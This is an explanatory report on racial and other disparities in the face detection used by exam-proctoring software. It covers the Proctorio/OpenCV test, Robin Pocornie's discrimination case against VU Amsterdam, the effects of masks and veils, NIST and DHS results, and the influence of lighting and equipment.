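### The test of the detectors linked to Proctorio

Proctorio said early in the pandemic that it had heard of "fewer than five" cases in which race had caused problems with face recognition. Lucy Satheesan, a software researcher and student at a university that used the product, thought this unlikely and examined the code of its Chrome extension. The face detection files had the same names as files published by OpenCV, a free computer vision library. Satheesan then ran both sets of models on the same faces and got identical results. Motherboard, VICE's technology site, asked a security researcher to check the analysis for *Proctorio Is Using Racist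 Algorithms to Detect Faces* (2021), and the researcher recreated it.

The main test used nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace. The models failed to detect 57% of Black faces, 41% of Middle Eastern faces, 40% of white faces, 37% of East Asian faces, 35% of Southeast Asian or Indian faces, and 33% of Latinx faces. In one photograph of two women in nearly identical poses, the software drew a box around the white woman's face but not the Black woman's.

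These percentages are a poor guide to what happens in an exam. The photographs must be much harder for the models than ordinary webcam video, because no university would keep a product that failed to detect white students 40% of the time. The results also do not get consistently worse as skin gets darker. The models did better on Southeast Asian and Indian faces than on white ones, which suggests that the type of picture in each group affected the results as well as the faces. Still, Black faces were the only group for which the models failed more than half the time.

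Proctorio did not say directly whether it used OpenCV's models. A spokesperson, Meredith Shadle, sent Motherboard a link to the company's licences page, which includes one for OpenCV, and wrote that the public reports did not fully capture how the technology worked. She did not say whether Proctorio had adapted the models. Further training on webcam images would probably make them work better in exams, but Satheesan's finding that the two sets of models performed identically makes it less likely that Proctorio did such training.

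Proctorio's later objection, that FairFace's pictures are unlike exam video, is stronger. In the same reply, the company says that Satheesan and a co-author have themselves called the work "a flawed blog post that relied on an unrepresented dataset". The difference between the pictures and exam video explains why the models missed so many faces of every race, but not why they missed Black faces most, unless the unsuitable pictures happened to be more common among those labelled Black. A test on webcam recordings of adults at desks would avoid the problem, and Proctorio is much better placed than a student to run one.

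In January 2021, before the test came out, Proctorio (2021) wrote to six US senators that "trustworthy, secure, and equitable technology" was at the core of its work.

### Robin Pocornie's case against Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, took her exams at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam through Proctorio in 2020–21. During the startup check, the software had to find a face in the webcam image. Pocornie said it often failed to find hers and displayed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". She also said it shut her out several times during exams, and she had to log in again. It worked only when she pointed an extra light at her face, according to NL Times' *Webcam exam software "discriminatory," doesn't recognize darker skin tones, says student*.

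Pocornie complained to the university, which replied that it could not establish an objective link between her skin colour and how well the software worked. In July 2022, with support from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, she took the complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute rules on discrimination complaints, but its rulings are not binding and it cannot impose fines or award damages. The case soon reached parliament, where the education minister, Dijkgraaf (2022), answered that educational institutions are responsible for ensuring that students can study free of discrimination.

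#### The first ruling, December 2022

The complaint concerned indirect discrimination. As Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues explain in *From data subjects to data suspects*, Dutch law defines this as an apparently neutral rule or practice that particularly harms a group, such as people of a certain race. A webcam check that everyone must pass appears neutral, but it is indirect discrimination if it works less well for Black students and the university cannot justify using it.

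Pocornie had no effective way to inspect the software. According to its press release, republished in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), the Institute accepted academic research showing that face detection usually performs worse on darker skin. It did so because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in similar cases that a complainant may rely on more general data. Pocornie and the university also agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble. Together, these facts were enough for a presumption of discrimination, so the university had to show that it had not discriminated.

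VU had not yet done so. It cited an outside study that Proctorio had commissioned, but the study was not public and the Institute could not check it. The university had also looked at its login records but had not properly compared Pocornie with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reported that VU had not even provided the other students' average login times. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to produce better evidence. This was the first time anyone had persuaded the Institute that discrimination by an algorithm was plausible, and its chair, Jacobine Geel, called the interim ruling an important moment.

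#### The final ruling, October 2023

VU then submitted a statistical analysis, and this time the Institute accepted its defence. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the Institute's ruling that Pocornie "did not experience more problems during her exams than other students". She had taken longer to pass verification in one exam and had needed to restart during it. The Institute attributed this to causes other than skin colour, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses.

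According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie took 15 exams and got into 14 of them within a minute. Getting into the other took two minutes, and she and a support agent concluded in an online chat that her glasses were the problem. Because a failed camera test automatically opens a support chat and no other exam had a chat transcript, the company infers that she passed the check in one or two attempts in the other 14 exams.

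These records leave out the lamp that Pocornie said she had shining in her face during her exams. If she needed the lamp to get in, her quick logins show only that it worked, and another student who logged in just as quickly may not have needed one. A lamp can also cause glare on glasses, so the two explanations for her trouble may not be separate.

Fifteen exams are also too few to reveal a moderate difference in error rates. If the check failed 10% of the time for darker-skinned students and 3.3% of the time for everyone else, and each failure were independent, a darker-skinned student would still have about a 55% chance of no more than one failure in 15 exams, compared with 91% for other students. A single delay could easily occur under either rate. To test the software, the university would have to compare many darker-skinned students with many lighter-skinned ones, as the Louisville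 team did.

The Institute examined only Pocornie's own case, however, and said that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticised this choice. The Dutch digital rights group had analysed VU's statistics at the request of the Racism and Technology Center. It argued that they did not show that the software was free of discrimination, and noted that one of the university's professors had written them. Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Center, said the ruling showed how hard it is to prove legally that an algorithm discriminates.

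Appelman has a point, though the law had already helped Pocornie a good deal by moving the burden of proof to the university. Giannopoulou and colleagues, writing between the two rulings, noted that a university might find it hard to prove that it had not discriminated if nobody could see how the algorithm worked. VU succeeded without explaining the algorithm, by showing that Pocornie's exams had gone about as smoothly as other students'. Other universities could use the same defence against an individual complaint even if their software fails more often for Black students as a group.

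The Institute also did not fault VU for failing to test the software for discrimination before using it. It accepted that the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio, according to *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* in the campus newspaper Ad Valvas. Giannopoulou and colleagues take a stricter view of the law, arguing that before universities introduce a proctoring feature, they must make sure it does not unduly disadvantage any students. The pandemic would be a much weaker excuse for a university that buys the software today.

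#### The complaint itself

Pocornie won on one point. The Institute ruled that VU's seven-month delay in dealing with her complaint was racial discrimination, even though the university handled the complaint fairly quickly once it started. A university can therefore discriminate by neglecting a complaint about software, even if the software turns out not to have discriminated against the person complaining.

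VU Amsterdam apologised, and in its *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) it promised to review its complaint procedures and to reconsider whether it could run remote exams responsibly, taking into account students who cannot come to campus. Pocornie told Times Higher Education, "I had to take my exams with a light in my face," which her white fellow students did not have to do. She was disappointed with the result but said that the case had made institutions think harder about whether their technology works equally well for everyone.

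### Replications and audits

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Louisville study in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (2025), examined proctors' decisions by nationality, gender and age, but did not test skin tone or face detection. Burgess and colleagues' results for Examplify cannot substitute for a replication, because they concern face verification and the racial differences changed direction between sets of photographs.

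The vendors have not published new audits from those years that would answer the question, and Proctorio still does not make its audit reports public. In its reply about the Pocornie case, Proctorio concedes that it is not acceptable to tell people who are having trouble getting into an exam that there is no significant bias.

BABL AI, an American auditing firm, has worked on the issue with Proctorio and HackerRank. *BABL AI Recognized for Assistance in Online Test Monitoring Software* (Werner, 2023), a post on the firm's website, credits it with a role in "addressing biases" in Proctorio's software, without specifying what the biases were or what changed. BABL AI also carried out the 2024 audit for HackerRank, examining the company's claims about its bias tests and the documents behind them. HackerRank published a summary, so outsiders can at least see which photographs the company used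 and question whether they were suitable, but they cannot do this with Proctorio's audits.

Respondus says it publishes the results of its own evaluations "when possible", but its white paper cannot show how many flags students with different skin tones get in real exams. Universities could find out fairly easily. The Louisville team needed only the instructors' reports, the startup photographs and the university's records of race and sex. Any institution that uses Respondus Monitor already has the first two.

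## What do face masks and other coverings do to detection?

A mask covers the nose and mouth, which face software uses to find a face and to check whose it is. The software may therefore miss a masked student or mistake them for somebody else. During the pandemic, a mask could prevent a student from starting an exam in Respondus Monitor. Face-matching software has since become much better at matching masked faces, but there is little public evidence on how well exam products detect them.

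### What a mask hides from the software

One older type of face detector divides an image into small cells, records which way the edges between light and dark run in each cell, and looks for a pattern that resembles a face. A mask covers the edges around the nostrils and lips with plain cloth. Golob (2022), in *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance*, tested a detector of this type and a neural network on four collections of photographs, before and after adding masks digitally. The older detector found 89% of the uncovered faces but only 65% of the masked ones. The neural network's detection rate fell from 98.5% to 78%, and to 64% on a collection of photographs with extreme poses and expressions.

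Some detectors also look for particular points on the face. The popular detector MTCNN uses the nose and mouth, and *Masked Face Dataset Generation and Masked Face Recognition* (2023) reports that it often failed to find masked faces. Newer detectors do better, but masks still cause them trouble. *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection* (2023) blacked out half of each face and found that the best detectors were about 80% accurate on easy and medium pictures and 60% on hard ones. These detectors were trained only on ordinary pictures, so training them on masked faces would probably improve the results.

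Even if the software finds a masked face, it may misplace the landmarks it uses to line up the face. Golob found that, with the older detector, the average error for 68 landmarks rose from about 7% to 17% of the distance between the eyes. That average leaves out pictures in which the software found no face.

Matching also suffers because masks hide part of the face. Golob trained a network to recognise ten people, and its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 86.7% when they wore masks. Retraining it on masked pictures raised accuracy to 95.2%, so the uncovered part of the face is evidently enough to tell ten people apart. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024), in *Mask-up*, mapped which parts of a picture influenced another network, VGG-Face. When it matched a masked face correctly, it had relied on the area around the eyes in both the masked and unmasked pictures. It tended to fail when the areas it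 relied on did not overlap, for instance because the mask covered the bridge of the nose.

### Masked students in Respondus exams

Minnesota State University, Mankato's *Updating Respondus Settings to Fix Known Issue with Facial Recognition and Masks* warns instructors that masks can stop students from starting a quiz, cause needless flags, and pause the quiz while the student tries to fix the problem. *Addressing Respondus Questions*, from the Stearns Center for Teaching and Learning at George Mason University in Virginia, also describes failed startup checks and repeated alerts. It notes that some students had to wear masks because they took the exam in a library or testing centre that required them. Neither university reports how many students had trouble.

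The lockouts and alerts come from two settings that are on by default. One prevents the exam from opening if the startup check cannot find a face, and the other alerts the student whenever the software stops detecting their face during the exam. Both universities tell instructors they can turn these settings off. A masked student can then start the exam and work without interruption while the camera keeps recording.

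This has a drawback for the rest of the class. Without the startup check, a student whose camera points at the ceiling can begin the exam without noticing, and without the alerts, nobody will tell them to move it. The instructor may end up with two hours of useless video. Neither university claims that changing the settings also stops the flags, so a masked student might finish the exam undisturbed and never learn that the software had marked them as missing throughout. An instructor who opens the recording will quickly see someone in a mask sitting at a desk, which the priority scores alone would not reveal.

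Minnesota State also suggests letting students take the quiz somewhere they can safely remove their masks. This keeps all the checks but requires students to find a suitable room. That may be impossible for someone who went to the library because their home is crowded or has a poor connection.

The Stearns Center also describes a compromise in which students take their masks off only for the startup check and the instructor turns off the later alerts. It recommends this only where students are allowed to remove their masks. In all these cases, the instructor has to choose the settings before the exam, and a student who discovers the problem cannot change them.

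Both guides appear to date from the pandemic, before Respondus replaced its vision software, so masks may cause fewer problems now.

### What NIST found in 2020

The largest tests of face software on masks come from NIST. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 matching algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic, using 6.2 million images of a million people. They compared good-quality photographs from immigration applications with pictures of travellers at the American border, after digitally adding masks to the border pictures. Those pictures came from Logitech webcams (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, 2020), so they are more like exam images than most test photographs are. But an attendant had pointed the camera at each traveller,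 and nobody does that for a student at home.

NIST announced that even the best algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50% on masked faces, but this range combines two results. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with the mask that covered the most. Many other algorithms that worked well on uncovered faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. Some did even worse, as the table shows for a wide blue mask that covers the nose in the usual way.

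| Developer of the algorithm | Genuine pairs rejected, no mask | Genuine pairs rejected, masked | Masked images the software could not process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Rank One | 1.3% | 55% | 36% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 65% | 0.7% |

The last column counts images from which the software produced no set of measurements, usually because it detected no face or too little of one. NIST also counts these as rejections, so the previous column includes them. They make up roughly two-thirds of Rank One's rejections but almost none of Idemia's. Idemia's software processed nearly every masked face but failed to match most of them. A university therefore cannot tell from the overall error rate whether masks mainly cause a product to miss faces or to fail to match them.

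Among all the algorithms, one failed to process 93% of images with this mask, while several processed every image. An algorithm can process an image without finding the face, because it may take measurements from something else in the picture.

#### Shape, colour and coverage

Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors. For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the false non-match rate by about 10, one worn normally by 25, and one that reached almost to the eyes by 36. Wide masks that covered the cheeks caused about twice as many errors as rounder ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light blue ones. Neurotechnology's false non-match rate, for example, was 35% with light blue masks and 49% with black ones. Ngan and colleagues did not know why colour mattered.

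They also warn that trying again may not help. A student who fails because of a shadow can move the lamp, but if the algorithm does not work on masked faces, the second attempt will probably fail too.

When only the new picture showed a mask, the rate of false matches, in which software mistakes a stranger for someone else, mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. But in their second round of tests, reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka also put masks on the reference photographs, which made false matches 10 to 100 times as common for most algorithms. Some exam software, such as Examplify, takes its own reference photograph at the first login. If the student is wearing a mask then, the software may later accept a masked stand-in more easily.

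#### Newer algorithms

The second round added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March 2020, for a total of 152. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of 10. The best algorithms now failed between 2.4% and 5% of the time, about as often as the best ones had on uncovered faces in 2017. But the median false non-match rate fell by only about a quarter, and some algorithms that were good at matching uncovered faces still rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones.

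The best algorithms have improved a great deal since then. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* (2023) reports results from NIST's ongoing test as of December 2023. The leading algorithm, set to accept only one stranger in a million, rejected 0.60% of genuine masked pairs and 0.13% of unmasked ones. Masks still multiplied its rejection rate for genuine pairs by more than four, but from a very low level. Neurotechnology's own algorithm rejected 0.75% of the masked pairs, compared with 35% for the version in the table, even though the newer test used a stricter setting.

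None of these figures is a detection rate for a proctoring product. NIST mainly measured matching, and it used digital masks, which fit each face neatly and have no patterns or folds. A real black mask may also make the camera brighten the whole picture until the skin around the eyes is overexposed. Products like Respondus Monitor also have to keep finding the face throughout the exam, including when the student looks down to write. To find out how often they fail, someone would have to run them on recordings of students in real masks.

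### Do masks widen the racial gap?

Masks probably affect demographic groups differently in some systems. NIST postponed comparing demographic groups in both of its 2020 reports, so the best evidence comes from Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests on real people wearing real masks. DHS invited companies to test their cameras and matching software at a facility in Maryland. In 2020, 582 volunteers took part, with a choice of masks that included their own (DHS, 2020).

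AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) describes a trial of 60 combinations of camera and software. A combination passed if it photographed and correctly matched at least 95% of people. With uncovered faces, 32 combinations passed for white volunteers and 22 for Black volunteers. When volunteers wore their own masks, even the best combinations fell short of 95% for Black volunteers, though they still reached it for white volunteers.

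A pass mark shows which group did worse but not by how much, since a fall from 96% to 94% looks the same as a fall from 96% to 60%. The source of the extra errors matters more for proctoring. Some came from poorer matching, but the systems also failed more often to take a picture at all, which also affected Black volunteers most. The systems have to detect a face before they take the picture, much as exam software has to detect one. Yevgeniy Sirotin, the facility's technical director, suggested that a bright white mask against darker skin disrupts the contrast around the face.

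The average system in the 2021 trial correctly identified 86% of people in masks and 95% of those without, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). The median for people in masks had been lower in 2020, at 77%. Three-quarters of the errors in 2021 occurred while taking the photograph, and the rest in matching. These systems had less than five seconds per person and no staff to help, so they may have missed people whom a webcam would eventually have detected.

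*Mask-up* found some very large gaps in matching. Jaiswal and colleagues compared photographs with digitally masked copies of the same photographs, using 13 face recognition systems. On one set of high-quality portraits, the commercial system Face++ matched white men in blue cloth masks 57 percentage points more often than Black men in the same masks. Amazon's system made no errors on those portraits, and so showed no gap. (The exam platform WISEflow uses an Amazon algorithm, though its settings may differ.)

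The study's headline gaps are less informative because many are between groups of people who also wore different masks. The largest, 87 points for ArcFace, is between Latino men in surgical masks and Black men in N95 masks. The test shows that some systems produce very different results for masked people of different races, but it had no unmasked comparison, so it does not show how much of the gap the masks caused.

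Human review may not correct errors about identity. Jaiswal and colleagues asked 85 people to match a masked celebrity to one of three uncovered faces. On average, they chose the right face in about 8 of 20 cases. An instructor who knows the student should do much better, but a stranger at a proctoring company may not. False missing-face flags are easier to correct, since a reviewer only has to see that someone is there.

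### Students who cannot uncover their faces

Some students still need masks because an infection would be dangerous for them or for someone they live with. *Face Recognition and Face Masks* (World Privacy Forum, July 2020) argued that nobody should have to risk their health by removing a mask for face recognition. A student alone in a bedroom can often take the mask off safely, but this may not be safe in a shared room. Students without a quiet home are the most likely to sit their exams in shared rooms.

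For an identity check, lowering the mask below the nose for a few seconds may be enough. NIST included masks in that position for this reason, and they caused less than half as many errors as masks worn normally. Lowering the mask is not a solution when software looks for a face throughout a two-hour exam, because the student would be unprotected the whole time. Turning off the face checks is safer, provided the instructor knows why the recording has so many flags.

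A niqab, the veil some Muslim women wear, covers the face except for the eyes. It hides at least as much as NIST's largest mask, and often the forehead too, so the error rates for masks probably understate the errors for women in niqabs. Asking a woman to lift her veil for the webcam also creates a recording of her uncovered face, which male instructors or company staff might later watch. *Deep learning for identification and face, gender, expression recognition under constraints* (2021) assembled 2,100 pictures of 150 people with veiled faces, partly so that software could learn to identify women in niqabs without their having to unveil.

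Without waiting for such software, a university could have a female member of staff check the student's identity in private, without recording it. The instructor could then give the student a copy of the exam with the face checks turned off. This would confirm only who started the exam. If the university also needs to know that nobody took her place later, it could repeat the private check at the end or offer a supervised room.

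Unlike a mask, a headscarf such as a hijab usually leaves the eyes, nose and mouth visible, but it can cover the edge of the jaw, which some software uses as a landmark. *Sejong Face Database* (2021) reports that caps and scarves lower detection accuracy by hiding landmarks, but it treats them as disguises, so its results may not apply to a headscarf that leaves the face uncovered.

Exam rules can cause trouble for these students even if the software finds their faces. A requirement to show both ears, for example, would force a student in a hijab to uncover part of her head on camera. The same private check would avoid this, and the staff member could look for earphones during it.

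## How do lighting, rooms, equipment and connections change the result?

Bad light, cheap cameras and slow connections all make a face harder to detect, but how much they matter depends on the software and often on the test-taker. In a recent American test, an older face detector missed an estimated 0.3% of people with the lightest skin and 24% of people with the darkest, although the same camera photographed everyone. A newer detector missed nobody in the same pictures.

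### Light and the camera

A webcam usually sets its exposure for the whole picture. If a student sits with their back to a bright window, the camera darkens the image, and the face becomes a near-silhouette with few edges for the detector to use. Light from the side leaves half the face in shadow. In a dim room, the camera either amplifies a weak signal, which adds speckle, or exposes each frame for longer, which blurs movement.

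Even a small lamp or window behind the student can cause a low face detection flag, according to the University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor*. In April 2026, the University of Central Arkansas was still passing on Respondus' warning that bad lighting can cause "missing" flags. Respondus says its software also prompts students to fix bad lighting because instructors want to see their faces. A student can therefore get lighting alerts even when the software has no trouble finding their face.

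There is little measured evidence from real exams. Light direction was not significantly related to flags among the Louisville students as a whole, but Burgess and colleagues found in studio tests that it could greatly affect face matching.

The camera's position also affects the result. Students often push a laptop screen back during an exam without thinking, which leaves only their eyes and forehead in the picture. Respondus added a prompt to tilt the camera down when this happens. Using a laptop on a lap or bed causes a similar problem because the camera moves whenever the student does.

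Older equipment can fail in less obvious ways. STLCC's *Facial Detection Failing*, a help page from St. Louis Community College, warns that background Windows updates can interfere with face detection. If nothing else works, it suggests trying another webcam, Wi-Fi network or computer, which is little help to a student who has only one laptop and is about to start an exam.

### Glasses, hats and height

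The best measurements of these factors come from airport-style kiosks designed to photograph travellers. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two of these kiosks. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture for 2 volunteers, and the other failed for 44.

The worse kiosk used a Haar cascade, an older face detector from the free OpenCV library. It finds faces by looking for patterns of light and dark rectangles, such as a dark band across the eyes above lighter cheeks. To check whether the detector was the cause of the problem, the team tested three detectors on the pictures from the better kiosk: the Haar cascade, an older detector from another free library, Dlib, and a newer neural network. The Haar cascade missed 8.36% of the faces, Dlib's detector 4.02% and the neural network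 none.

The team then estimated how much each factor changed the chance of a miss, holding the others constant. A dash means the factor did not improve the statistical model enough to be included.

| Factor | Haar cascade (OpenCV) | Dlib's older detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest to darkest skin | 0.28% to 24.34% | 0.32% to 5.91% |
| Without and with glasses | 1.79% to 11.88% | – |
| Without and with a head covering | 1.79% to 7.27% | 1.03% to 7.94% |
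| Shortest to tallest person | – | 0.02% to 22.80% |

The figures for the extremes are rough; the 24.34%, for example, has a standard error of eight percentage points. The effect of height may be an effect of camera angle, since a fixed camera films a tall person from lower down. If so, a badly tilted laptop could cause the same kind of error.

The volunteers had also posed for identity photographs, facing the camera against a grey background without glasses or hats. On those pictures, the Haar cascade missed 0.32% of faces and the other two detectors missed none. A company that tests its software only on photographs like these could therefore find almost no errors and no racial gap, then sell a product that fails when students take exams at home.

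None of these were exam products, and a student has more time than a traveller to adjust their position. But developers still use the older detectors because they are free and easy to install. People download OpenCV's Python package more than half a million times a day.

### Connections, sounds and other people

When a connection is slow, Respondus Monitor lowers the frame rate of the video. Yoder-Himes and colleagues explain that the picture may break into blocks or lose whole segments, and the software then has trouble detecting the face. Respondus Monitor also flags the lower frame rate and any interruption, so a weak connection can produce flags even if the software detects the face throughout.

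Distance can make this worse. Rutgers' *Respondus Lockdown Browser & Monitor* warns that the software may not work properly for some students outside the United States, including in China. It tells instructors to run a practice quiz and have a backup plan, such as a one-to-one exam over Zoom.

Many products also listen for speech, since a student might be getting answers from someone in the room. But as *Understanding Automated Proctoring Annotations* notes, the software may mistake other noise for speech, and a student who reads a question aloud will also trigger a flag. Sirens, televisions and similar noises were audible in more than 10% of the Louisville recordings.

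A housemate who walks past can trigger a flag for a second face. The University of Houston lists people walking behind the student, and other background movement, as causes of low face detection. The student may therefore get separate flags for too many faces and too few.

### What blur and dim light do to different faces

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested how well face detectors work on degraded images. They degraded each of 66,662 photographs and video frames in 15 ways, including speckle, blur, simulated weather and digital compression, at five levels of severity. They ran the resulting five million images through commercial detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three leading academic detectors.

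The team compared what each detector found in a damaged picture with what it had found in the clean version. The results therefore measure how easily damage changes what a detector finds, and do not count faces that it misses even in the clean version.

Only one of the four image collections, Casual Conversations, had labels for skin type and lighting. Respondus has used the same collection to evaluate its own software. On these images, damage disturbed all six detectors more for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, and it disturbed five of the six more in dim light than in bright light. Across the collections, the oldest people always had worse results than middle-aged people. Men had worse results than women in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and collection, which surprised the researchers because earlier work on face recognition had found the opposite. The commercial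 detectors were no fairer than the academic ones.

The most unexpected result was that the gap between darker and lighter skin fell to zero in dim light. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tested the detection of whole people, also found similar performance across skin tones in dim light and an advantage for lighter skin in good light. Dim light is not a solution, because it made most of the detectors less reliable. The gap therefore probably closed because lighter-skinned people lost their advantage.

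In face matching, however, poor images may widen the gap between demographic groups. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used computer-generated faces and found that missed matches became more unequal as image quality fell. Black and Asian women had the highest rates of missed matches, and turned heads and low resolution were especially harmful. A university therefore cannot assume that bad video affects everyone equally, or that it always widens the gap.

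### Areeb Khan and the Teninbaum report

In September 2020, Areeb Khan failed to log in to the practice bar exam and received a message giving "poor lighting" as the reason. In a September 8 post reproduced by Tecnológico de Monterrey, Khan said that the room was well lit and that the problem might have "nothing to do with lighting". ExamSoft, which makes Examplify, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that its identification process was "non-biased", according to the foundation's story in The Christian Science Monitor.

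Other candidates who were not white reported the same message that month. According to The Verge's *ExamSoft's proctoring software has a face-detection problem*, Gabe Teninbaum, a light-skinned law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, tried to reproduce the error and could not. One person's attempt proves little, but it gave Khan's suspicion some support.

Teninbaum then wrote a report proposing a workaround. Schools would give every student the same generic reference picture in ExamID, ExamSoft's identity check, so that everybody fails it. A setting called deferred identification would let them all start the exam anyway, and staff would compare the photographs by eye afterwards. This treats students equally because the automated check no longer distinguishes between them. It suits a law school whose staff know their students, but it would be a lot of work for a bar examiner with thousands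 of candidates.

Teninbaum also wanted schools to be able to switch deferred identification on and off themselves. Biometric Update's *Report alleges bias in ExamSoft facial recognition feature, proposes improvements* also reports that ExamSoft made the setting the default by the end of 2020. The change dealt with the worst consequence, being locked out, but did not make the matching more accurate. A student whom the software failed to recognise could still worry about it throughout the exam.

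In a letter to US senators, which Above the Law's *ExamSoft Tells Senators That Facial Recognition Problems Are Everyone's Fault But Theirs* (2021) quotes at length, ExamSoft said it had looked for systemic problems linked to race or gender and found none. It said the most common causes of trouble were connections, lighting and poor pictures (from a dirty lens, for example). It also said it kept no statistics on users' inquiries about the accuracy of its face recognition. Without such statistics, it would have been hard to notice if some groups had more trouble than others.

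### Why lighting and skin tone are hard to separate

ExamSoft could be right to blame lighting and still have a racial problem. The brightness of a face on camera depends on how much light reaches the skin and how much the skin reflects. Dark skin reflects less, so it looks darker on camera under the same desk lamp. A pale wall behind the student can make this worse, because the camera may lower its exposure to suit the wall. An engineer could reasonably call the underexposed face a lighting problem, even though a lighter-skinned student in the same chair would have had no trouble.

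Cameras differ in how well they handle dark and light skin. In Government Executive's *GSA is looking for participants for its facial recognition study* (2023), a DHS official said that errors in an earlier test of face recognition on small groups generally came from cameras that had difficulty adjusting to dark skin, and less often to extremely light skin, and not mainly from the matching algorithms. Sirotin (2021), of the DHS test facility in Maryland, reported similar results from a test of one matching system with 11 camera systems. People whose faces appeared lighter got higher match scores, but the size of the effect depended on the camera. The lightness of the face predicted the scores better than race did.

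Too much light can put pale faces at a disadvantage. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied mugshots of women from the MORPH collection, where two pictures of the same white woman typically got a lower match score than two pictures of the same Black woman. Many of the white women's pictures were overexposed, which wipes out detail. When the team selected pictures with better-balanced brightness, the gap in scores shrank by up to 57.6%. This may help explain why Examplify's face model wrongly rejected white subjects slightly more often on mugshots from the same collection. The team had earlier found that two pictures of the same person also fail to match more often when one is much brighter than the other, as could happen if a student registers in daylight and takes the exam at night.

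Cook and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of skin tone from the effects of lighting and location. They measured skin with an instrument held against each person's temples, so bad lighting could not make anyone's skin seem darker than it was. Everyone used the same kiosks in the same place, so differences between people's homes could not explain the gap. The older detectors still missed people with darker skin more often, but the neural network missed nobody in the same pictures. Better lighting would probably have helped, but better software also helped and required nothing from the people being photographed.

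### A lamp aimed at the face

Students whose faces the software cannot find are usually told to add light. Kiana Caton, a Black law graduate, planned to keep a lamp shining directly on her face throughout the two-day California bar exam in October 2020. She told VentureBeat (2020) that the light sometimes gave her a headache and that she had learned to do this from other graduates with dark skin. Harwood's *Has Virtual Proctoring Gone Too Far?* describes how Sergine Beaubrun got through a mock bar exam by standing on a table with her laptop, her face next to the ceiling light. According to Above the Law, another Black candidate practised under perfect lighting and wore contact lenses instead of glasses.

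The advice makes some physical sense. Light from the front reduces shadows and brings out detail, and the Louisville students with darker skin were more often lit from behind or the side. But the evidence that a lamp works comes mostly from students' own accounts, which conflict. Robin Pocornie said Proctorio worked only with a light on her face, while extra lamps did not solve Khan's problem. A lamp can also reflect off glasses or overexpose the face, and Respondus Monitor prompts students to correct lighting that is too bright or too dark.

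A lamp can be painful for students who get migraines or are sensitive to light, and it distracts from the exam. Yoder-Himes and colleagues note that proctoring companies have recommended extra lighting specifically for students with darker skin, and see this advice as another possible trigger for stereotype threat. The advice is unfair even if nobody's marks suffer, because one group has to fix a fault in a product that the university chose.

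Some alternatives cost students nothing. A university can ask the whole class to face a window or a soft light, which avoids singling anyone out. VCU (2024) explains that instructors can switch Respondus Monitor to its relaxed setting after the exam, which makes "missing" flags less likely when a face is partly hidden. If a student cannot get past the startup check, a person can let them in. Pixel Envy's *Online proctoring programs* quotes a press report in which Mike Olsen, then Proctorio's chief executive, said its support staff could do this when the software failed in badly lit rooms. The most lasting solution is for the company to replace a detector that needs extra lighting.

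### Who has a suitable room and equipment

Proctoring guides tend to be written for students with a desk in a quiet room, a recent laptop and reliable broadband. VentureBeat reported that in a 2020 survey of Maryland bar exam applicants, more than 40% had no quiet place to take the exam without interruption. Many households were working and studying at home then, so the share may be lower now. But it may be higher among undergraduates, since law graduates are probably better housed than many of them.

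Yoder-Himes and colleagues cite research showing that American students of colour are less likely than white students to have broadband or a computer at home. A rule that treats every interrupted connection as suspicious can therefore affect racial groups differently even if the face detector works perfectly.

In September 2020, India's Supreme Court cancelled the National Law School of India University's remotely proctored admissions exam after a parent and a former university official sued. They argued that the exam was unfair to poorer applicants and those from marginalised areas, who might lack fast internet or a good enough computer.

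It is unclear how much errors would fall with better equipment. GSA, the US government agency behind the large test of identity checks on people's own phones, listed as a question for further analysis whether newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections. If they do, students with less money will face more suspicion for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

### Students who disappear from the data

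Studies that look for bias can leave out the students with the worst equipment. At Louisville, slow connections more often led to no video than to a connection flag, and the dataset did not include students without a video.

Differences in connection quality can lead software to flag one group of students more often than another. Suppose the software flags 10% of students with good connections and 50% of those with poor ones. Suppose also that there are two groups of 100 students, with 10 poor connections in the first and 40 in the second. If every exam produced a video, the software would flag 14% of the first group and 26% of the second.

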